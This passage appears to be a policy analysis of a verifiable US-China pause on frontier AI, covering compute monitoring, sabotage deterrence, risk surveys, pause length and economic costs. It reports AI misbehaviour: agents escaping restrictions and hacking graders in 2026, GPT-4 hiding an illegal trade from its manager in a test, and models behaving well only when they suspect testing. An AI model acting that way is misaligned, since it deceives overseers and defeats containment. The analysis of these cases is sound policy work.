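The only penalty for cheating is that the cheated country starts racing again, and it will do that only if racing is better for it than staying paused. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is no longer better once it carries more than a 53% risk of catastrophe. Gan's simulated race carries an 80% risk. With that figure, the threat of a race can sustain cooperation only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable. The threat therefore deters cheating least when AI is most dangerous, so an agreement needs some other way to punish cheats.

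### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

In the model, cheaper monitoring prolongs cooperation more than almost any other factor. Chips are the obvious thing to monitor first, because they are hard to make or hide in large numbers.

Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records and customs data. A registry could assign every new chip an ID and track it from manufacture to disposal, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari, who rated 20 hardware tools for readiness in April 2026, thinks registries are feasible in the near term because fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023.

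Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. If the world's stock equals about 44 million H100s, a 1% undercount would miss the equivalent of 440,000. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over two months.

Power use and heat can reveal chips that the count misses. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 440,000 of them would need roughly 300 megawatts before cooling. Grid operators would notice that much demand, and infrared satellites can detect the heat from undeclared data centres. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared, need about 11 kilowatts, no more than a fast home charger for an electric car. Remote sensing can therefore help find a large secret project but not a small one.

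Power use alone does not show whether a data centre is training AI or simulating the climate. Software can help distinguish the two by analysing patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only among users who were not trying to fool it. Even without deception, a 5% false-alarm rate would leave inspectors who screened a thousand honest data centres with fifty to investigate.

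That work needs people on site. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now but notes that it takes many staff and cannot be continuous. Governments may also resist it, because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating can also see commercial and military secrets. Gan notes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare for this reason. Gan's monitoring cost leaves out that danger, so his model may understate the burden of inspection.

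### Controls built into chips

Engineers might avoid some of this intrusion by building the checks into the chip. The simplest method verifies a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that software for this would cost less than $1 million over several years, using a few dozen servers.

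Measuring what a chip does is much harder. H100 chips already count operations, but engineers designed the counters to help find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A reliable meter would need tamper-resistant hardware, and nobody has yet built a working prototype. Existing secure modes can confirm what a single chip has run, but a frontier training run uses many thousands of chips together.

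| Readiness in April 2026 | Tools |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Inspections, cloud companies' records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | On-chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several governments have approved them |

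Few of the tools that a treaty most needs exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. Governments that agreed on a pause in 2027 would therefore have to manage without them until at least 2032.

Perfect protection against tampering is probably impossible, because a state holds its own chips and has laboratories that can take them apart. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later, since a state laboratory could alter individual chips but could hardly alter thousands by hand. A back door added at the factory is a more serious danger because it could affect a whole production run.

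Remote off-switches also face a political objection. A chip with one would slow down or stop unless an authority kept renewing its licence, so whoever ran that authority could shut down another country's data centres. China would be very unlikely to accept a switch controlled by the United States. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

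### Spies and whistleblowers

Even a secret programme that avoids every official inspection needs staff, who could report it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find such a programme, and neither needs new technology. Governments could offer whistleblowers large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty's offer of asylum could also cover whistleblowers' families.

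Intelligence agencies can look for unexplained purchases, chip rentals and well-known researchers disappearing from public life. Arms-control treaties since SALT I in 1972 have let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other surveillance, and have forbidden interference with them. An AI treaty could include the same terms.

When a state is suspected of a violation, inspectors still have to be able to search for evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used that right. Scher suggests a similar power for AI, perhaps with approval from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. That power would be stronger than the one in the draft treaty he co-wrote, which lets the United States and China block surprise inspections of their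 own territory.

### Checking limits on research

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on compute ineffective, so a long pause would probably have to restrict research as well. Research restrictions are much harder to verify. Scher cites a study of the innovations in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations required less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would allow clusters twice that size to go undeclared. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

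Researchers would find it harder to use what they discovered. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would have to test them on large clusters, which would be under inspection. Scher therefore recommends checking the code of every training run on those clusters for methods not published before the treaty. A secret group could still invent a better algorithm, but could not use it on the world's largest clusters without exposing itself.

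Scher also expects the law to deter most people. Estimates of how many could contribute to frontier AI range from a few thousand to tens of millions, and he thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. He guesses that making the work a crime would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would shrink to at most about 12%, and it would take more than sixty years to reduce the compute needed for a training run a thousandfold. But he calls his guess speculative, and progress would probably fall less than effort because the people who carried on could choose the most promising ideas.

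Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Many apply to publicly known organisations, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which could keep serving existing models. AI tools could screen their code and experiments and alert a human only when something looked wrong. Inspectors could also work there full time, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978. Other methods are much weaker. Polygraphs are unreliable, and signed promises from employees would not stop a determined government.

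AI that can do research undermines several of these methods. A secret programme that employs thousands of scientists is likely to have a defector, but one that uses copies of a model instead needs only chips and a few trusted operators. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem and expects AI to be doing much of the research by the time any treaty takes effect. He suggests limiting how well new models can do AI research, for example by capping computer code at 5% of their training data. This would not affect existing models, and a government planning to cheat would presumably keep copies of the most capable ones.

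Scher warns that governments could use the monitoring of scientists to suppress legitimate research or political opposition. Checks on AI systems raise fewer such objections than checks on people, which is one reason he prefers automated review.

On this evidence, the United States and China could probably verify a halt to the largest training runs with existing methods, but they could not verify a complete ban on research. This limit would matter more the longer a pause lasted.

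### Export controls and sanctions

Detecting a violation is useful only if it has consequences. Governments already use export controls on chips more than any other enforcement tool, and Ansari reports one expert assessment that these controls have been "mostly successful" despite smuggling. He also cites a game-theoretic study in which overly strict controls backfired because they drove the rival to develop its own chips faster.

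Export controls are more useful for slowing China down than for punishing it. The United States already restricts the sale of its best chips to China, so it cannot threaten to impose that penalty, though it could tighten the rules or offer to relax them in return for compliance. In Gan's model, protecting secrets slows the follower more than restricting hardware does. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months.

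Economic sanctions would hurt both sides. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. The White House was still trying to get shipments back to normal in September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Each country can seriously harm the other's economy, which gives both a reason to comply with a pause. But each would hesitate to impose sanctions over ambiguous evidence of a secret data centre.

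Sanctions work better against smaller countries. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined. The draft treaty's ban on selling AI chips to outsiders could work the same way as long as the treaty's members made nearly all the chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

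*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposes a harsher penalty. It argues that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore disable the project. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead.

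*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this threat of sabotage *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. It recommends that governments make the threat more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

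Critics doubt that states could observe rivals' AI progress well enough to use the threat effectively. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals might miss an important advance or wrongly believe one had happened. Unlike a missile launch, a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. States would also have to decide how much progress was too much, and a dangerous training run can look just like a commercial one.

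Sabotage destroys less than a nuclear attack. A country whose data centre burns down still has its researchers, its methods and probably copies of its models, so its rivals have only delayed the project and may have to strike again. The country could protect itself by burying its data centres or spreading its chips over many sites, which would also make them harder to inspect. An attack on the territory of a nuclear power could start a war, so the threat may not be believable, and carrying it out could do more harm than the project it was meant to stop.

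These objections are strongest where there is no agreement. A treaty can define the forbidden activity in advance, and inspections can replace some of the guesswork. If a rival cheated, a country could then respond with sabotage instead of racing, an option that Gan's model does not include. The draft treaty keeps sabotage as a last resort under those conditions. Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty looks much less safe, because each government would decide on its own, from incomplete intelligence, when to attack another.

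### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government has proposed a pause. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a president who sees AI mainly as a contest with China and a Congress too divided to act. Trump's remark about winning comes close to describing a prisoner's dilemma in which the prize is enormous and the winner does not expect to lose control of its own AI.

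China's government talks more about controlling AI, but it distrusts American proposals to slow down. In his September essay, Amodei called for restraint and asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

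The two governments did agree, at a summit in Washington later that month, to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each country should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

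A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, for instance if a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing took it for an act of war. But it would not limit what either country builds or let anyone check what they are building. The two governments have not agreed to track chips, which is part of the first stage of the path that Scher and colleagues describe.

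On December 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it would support the global, verifiable pause that Amodei had endorsed two days earlier. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China had noted the remarks. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？外交部回应* (2026) reports that she called for timely measures to keep AI from getting out of control, and said China supported detailed discussion and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations and in similar forums. Her answer left a pause open, but China gave up nothing by it because no government had made it an offer.

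It would be hard to persuade China to accept a pause that froze it in second place. In Gan's example, each country expects half of the control over what follows. If the leader expects 60%, the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat, and the last month in which cooperation can be sustained falls from 18.9 to 2.9. The United States could make a pause more attractive to China by relaxing its export controls, but more chips would also let China catch up faster if it cheated. The United States could reduce that danger by supplying chips only to data centres that inspectors were already monitoring.

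## How much risk would extra time remove?

A pause that both the United States and China kept to would still reduce the danger only if developers were better prepared at the end than at the start. The value of a year's delay is the fall in risk during that year, minus any harm or lost benefits from waiting, so it depends on how large the risk is and how fast it falls. There are many published estimates of how large the risk is, but hardly any of how fast it would fall during a pause.

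### How large the risk might be

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. One version asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median because some respondents gave very high figures.

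A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

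| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%.

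In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). If nobody acted to reduce the risks, they thought 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe in that time. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so these figures include events far milder than extinction.

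Both panels answered before the news in July that OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions, and some warnings have become more urgent since. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Both suggest that the 2023 median may be lower than what researchers would now estimate, though neither measures the risk itself.

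### Why the estimates are weak evidence

None of these numbers comes from a record of past catastrophes. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk complains that a percentage makes a personal judgement sound like a scientific finding. Such figures are also easily misreported. Her own article quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" and then restates it as a risk by 2030, which would more than double the implied annual risk.

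The answers also depend on who is asked. The audience at the public event at Harvard answered a question close to the 2023 one, and their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. Asking only experts in machine learning does not solve this problem either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

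Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do, or when. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. Both are right. The survey shows that worry about extinction is common in the field, but a respondent with no particular mechanism in mind can hardly tell a 2% risk from a 10% one.

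The estimates already include guesses about what people will do. Some LEAP forecasters gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity could die. Citing those figures as a reason for governments not to act would be circular.

The surveys therefore justify treating a risk of several per cent as a serious possibility. They cannot establish whether the true figure is 3% or 30%, and they were not designed to measure how much a delay would help.

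### What delay is supposed to achieve

Amodei makes the most definite claim, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Industry employees have also asked for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement whose 1,171 signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, says that people may need more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The statement does not estimate how much time this would take.

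Amodei's claim that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little is too strong. Models could already deceive people in tests. In November 2023 the evaluator Apollo Research showed GPT-4 making an illegal insider trade in a simulated company and then hiding the reason from its manager. Governments could also have used the time to set up inspections while there were far fewer chips to count. But the models of 2023 could not have produced the failures that alarm Amodei now, such as swarms of agents attacking computers on their own initiative, so researchers would have had to guess at them.

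Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him more about the future than about the past. They think present methods are the wrong kind, so improving them for a year or two would barely reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues likewise want alignment research to have a record of success over many years before a halt ends.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one of the few people who have estimated how much difference political will would make. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, from Plan A, with the most support for dealing with the danger, to Plan E, with almost none. He estimates a 7% risk of an AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Under Plan D, the second worst, a small team inside a company can use a limited share of the company's computing power for safety.

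Delay accounts for only part of the gap of 68 percentage points. A world with more political will would also spend more on safety research, guard its models better and have company leaders who listened to their safety staff. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the actions of people inside the companies matter most. Takeover is also not the same as extinction. He has guessed elsewhere that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive.

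LEAP provides a second, indirect estimate. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is eight points lower if progress is slow until 2030 than if it is rapid, and forecasters on both sides said that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If a slowdown of about three and a half years, from mid-2026 to 2030, caused the whole difference, each year would remove more than two points. That probably overstates the effect of a pause. In many of the worlds the experts imagined, progress would be slow because AI had turned out to be hard to improve, and it might then stay slow for decades, whereas a pause would leave AI as easy to improve as before.

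The experts in the Queensland study also expected "pragmatic mitigations" to cut the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to 5 within the same five years. If governments can take those steps while development continues, the reduction should not be counted as a benefit of a pause. A pause helps with work that could not otherwise be finished in time, which probably includes solving the harder problems of alignment.

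### When another year stops being worthwhile

Suppose that launching superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that waiting a year would lower it to 15%. Each further year of delay would remove 60% as much risk as the year before, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Suppose also that each year of delay does as much harm as an extra percentage point of risk.

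| Years of delay | Risk removed in that year | Remaining risk | Remaining risk plus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 14.1 |

The fourth year of a pause removes slightly more from the total than it adds, and the fifth removes less than it adds, so the best pause lasts four years. Pausing a year more or less hardly matters, since the total stays between 13.1 and 13.5. Not pausing at all would raise the total by almost seven points. The risk never falls below 7.5%, however long the pause, because the yearly reductions shrink too quickly to add up to more than 12.5 points.

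If the first year removes *g* points, each later year removes *q* times as much as the one before, and a year costs *c*, then year *n* is worthwhile as long as

*g* × *q*^(*n* − 1) > *c*.

The next table applies this rule to other starting risks in the same proportions, so the first year always removes a quarter of the risk.

| Starting risk | Best delay if a year costs 0.2 points | 1 point | 2 points |
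|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 years | None | None |
| 5% | 4 years | 1 year | None |
| 10% | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 5 years | 4 years |

People who disagree greatly about the risk may therefore disagree only moderately about how long to delay. If each year of delay is as bad as one percentage point of risk, someone who puts the risk at 50% wants just three more years of delay than someone who puts it at 10%.

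All of this assumes that the first year helps most. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, later years could help more. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for nine years while scientists look for a new approach, then drops to 5% in the tenth, and each year of waiting adds one percentage point to the total. A ten-year pause would bring the total to 15%, compared with 20% for launching at once, but a three-year pause would raise it to 23%. A government that reviewed the pause annually, and continued it only if the past year had lowered the total, would stop after the first year.

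If the breakthrough took 16 years, the total would be 21 and launching at once would be slightly better. Someone who started from a 95% risk could wait more than 80 years for the same breakthrough and still be better off. People can therefore reject Amodei's one or two years as useless and yet demand decades, because they think the risk is much larger and the gains come late.

### What today's models can teach

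Whether the gains come early depends largely on how much researchers can learn from existing models, and there is plenty of work to do on those. In one procedure that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog, researchers audit a model during training with many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings. If they find signs of misalignment, such as the model only pretending to share its makers' aims, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so hard.

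In a race, a company has to fit this work between one model and the next. During a pause, researchers could repeat the cycle many times, and a series of similar failures would be useful evidence that present methods are inadequate. They could also train small models to behave badly and check whether audits catch them. Security engineers could improve containment and monitoring, neither of which requires a stronger model.

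The incidents at OpenAI and other companies in 2026 suggest that such work is overdue. Existing models show, on a small scale, several of the behaviours that people feared from later models, including pursuing a goal by forbidden means and trying to hack the system that graded them. The agents did little lasting damage, so researchers can study what went wrong and test whether a fix works. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that a pause would be more useful now than in 2023.

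It is weaker evidence about how quickly the risk would fall. Better containment might have stopped these agents without making them any more likely to stay within limits. OpenAI's delay in noticing them was a failure of supervision that ordinary engineering could probably correct. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard companies look and how candid they are, so fewer reports in a year would not prove that models had become safer.

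Researchers can answer some questions only by studying a stronger model. An AI that is much better than people at detecting tests might behave well whenever it suspected one, so an audit's success on a model without that ability would not show that it still worked. Even if alignment is very hard, it can look easy until AI becomes powerful enough to exploit the difference. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by giving today's models hints that they are being tested, or by having a strong model try to get past the supervision of a weaker one, but they cannot eliminate it because nobody knows which abilities the next generation will have.

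PauseAI hopes that researchers could learn from the larger training runs that regulators approved as safe. But regulators would find it hardest to confirm the safety of the runs that would teach researchers most. If researchers could make no progress without those runs, PauseAI would fall back on other technologies to increase human intelligence, which would take far longer than a year or two. Bostrom instead assumes in his models that researchers learn fastest once they have the dangerous system itself. If he is right, pausing now would use up some of the world's patience when each year of delay helps least. But researchers can use what they learn from the system only if they can contain it while they study it, and the breakouts of 2026 make that uncertain.

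### Would a pause end in a jump?

Extra time could even increase the danger if it built up an overhang of computing power that developers could use as soon as a ban on training ended. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who warned that the computing power available for a given price had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, if the ban left hardware research alone, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

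Over a shorter pause, the growing number of chips would matter more than their price. Suppose training stops for three years but nothing else does. The world's AI computing power has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and methods may improve about threefold a year. The table compounds these rates over three years, then shows the result if a treaty also freezes the stock of chips and slows research to the rates considered earlier.

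| What continues during the pause | Growth in effective compute after three years |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 970-fold |
| Research at its recent speed | 27-fold |
| Only small, public experiments | 7-fold |
| Very little, because a research ban mostly works | 2-fold |

GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. A developer who came out of an unrestricted pause with a thousandfold advantage could skip a generation of models. If the stock of chips were frozen, the jump would be smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if research continued as before.

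The top figure is an upper limit. Companies buy chips partly to train new models and would probably buy fewer if they could not, and methods improve more slowly when nobody can test them at scale. The pause also would not make AI more capable than it would otherwise have been by that date, since developers would have used the same chips and ideas as they arrived. The harm would come from the sudden jump in capability, because the world would miss the intermediate models, whose failures give people warning and something to study.

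Three conditions make a large jump likely: the inputs keep accumulating, the limits disappear all at once, and developers race to use what they have saved up. A treaty can address each of them. PauseAI, like Scher and colleagues, also wants to stop improvements in hardware and algorithms. Members could also raise the limit in steps and study the new models after each step.

PauseAI's other answer is that nobody should lift the pause until developers can build AI safely, when a jump would be much less dangerous. This works only if the pause ends as planned. If a member breaks the agreement or a new government withdraws from it, the jump comes before developers can build AI safely. Limits on chips and research protect against that too, provided they start on the first day of the pause. The limits on research would be difficult to verify, but freezing the stock of chips accounts for most of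 the effect in the table, and chips are easier to count.

### Deciding when to stop waiting

Negotiators of a pause would have to agree on how it ends. In July 2026, Finke reviewed eight groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies what achievement would make the whole agreement unnecessary. Their terms for ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early. Finke distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the limit on training compute, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement, and expects the limit to rise in gradual steps rather than the agreement to end all at once.

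A good condition should track the real risk, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. Members should be able to tell whether it has been met. It should leave them enough freedom that they don't cheat or walk out, and it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar. Finke rates the main candidates as follows:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
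|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Setting a fixed date is the simplest way to end a pause, but also the most likely to produce an overhang, because developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare for that day. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships. In 1934, Japan began designing the battleship *Yamato* at about twice the permitted size, and that December it gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan laid down the ship less than a year later.

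Incidents are easy to count, and Finke cites a database that recorded 370 in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But a period with few incidents under the treaty would mainly show that the permitted models were safe, not that stronger ones would be. Anyone who wanted the pause to continue could also stage an incident.

Members care most about progress in safety, but it is hard to define. Zou and colleagues, whose work Finke describes, paid people to spend a fixed time trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. A system that failed the public test would therefore have met a condition based on the first one.

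Members could instead ask a council of experts to forecast the chance of extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The council would face all the problems of the existing surveys, and countries would argue over who sat on it. It could more easily judge specific questions, such as whether researchers can explain a capable model's outputs completely in terms of concepts that people understand, or prove a limit on how often the model does harm. But Finke thinks no single condition of this kind would be enough.

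Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a member could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes this clause in case a country outside the treaty catches up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

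Five years is close to the best delay in the first example above, where most of the gains come early. If safety needs a scientific breakthrough that takes ten years, the same plan risks causing the harms of delay but ending before the benefit arrives. PauseAI's rule, by contrast, keeps the limits until there is broad agreement that AI can be built safely, so a single stubborn member or faction of experts could prolong the pause after the danger had passed.

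## What a long pause would cost besides delayed benefits

A member that prolonged a pause after the danger had passed would prolong the pause's harms, including deaths that better medicine might have prevented. Shutting down part of an industry and policing it could also shrink the economy, concentrate power, or even start a war.

### The value of the models people already have

Even a strict halt could leave today's models in use, so its economic cost depends mostly on how much people would gain from better ones. The R Street Institute's 2023 op-ed *Stop the AI Pause* warned that a pause might delay improvements in detecting strokes and cancers early, in nuclear reactor efficiency and in climate forecasts. But specialised systems do much of this work, and most proposals for a halt would allow them.

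Official statistics show little gain from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only small effects on national productivity and suggests that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, total factor productivity, which measures how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, rose by just 0.07% once economists adjusted for how intensively firms used both.

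Studies of industries and firms are a little more favourable. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that AI raised productivity in its main model, though the result was less robust in an alternative one. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), surveyed executives reported gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than they believed. Most firms had adopted AI, but only shallowly.

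Firms still make only shallow use of AI, which weakens the economic case against a pause, because they could spend years learning to use existing models better. American factories took about four decades after the first power stations opened to get most of the benefit from electric motors. But Carollo and colleagues also expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, partly because the models keep improving, and a pause would stop that improvement.

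Nobody knows how much growth better models would add, but the cost of a pause can be calculated for any assumed amount. If AI is an ordinary technology that would raise growth from 2% to 3% a year, a five-year pause would lose about 16% of one year's output, or $14,000 for each American. On the figures Jones used, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, so the pause would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 0.15 percentage points. If AI would transform growth, raising it to 10%, the loss would be about $127,000 a person and the pause would have to lower the risk by about 1.3 points. Both dollar figures are too low, because output would still be behind when the pause ended.

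### What would happen to the building boom

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP, on American data centres and the equipment inside them. Stopping may be less likely to cause a recession than that figure suggests, because the boom appears to have added much less to GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the total is about 0.6%.

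A year earlier, Furman had calculated that the economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation left out the technology spending and assumed that everything else stayed the same. The newer one, which shows a much smaller effect, subtracts imports and accounts for the lower interest rates that would have encouraged more housebuilding and other investment without the boom.

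If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. He stresses that this is only one model. Capital Economics, a research firm, also expects no recession and puts the loss at about 0.3 points of growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. It thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, would suffer more. It forecasts that AI investment will fall in 2028 anyway, so a pause would not cause the whole decline.

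These forecasts describe investors losing enthusiasm, which would be a milder shock than a legal ban. Capital Economics expects developers to finish the data centres they have started, because customers still want AI services. A treaty that froze the stock of chips would leave many of those buildings empty. If all $840 billion of yearly spending stopped, and three quarters of that money would have gone to imports, the United States would directly lose about 0.6% of its output. That is much smaller than the 2.6% fall in 2009, but the estimate excludes the effects of falling share prices and unpaid debts.

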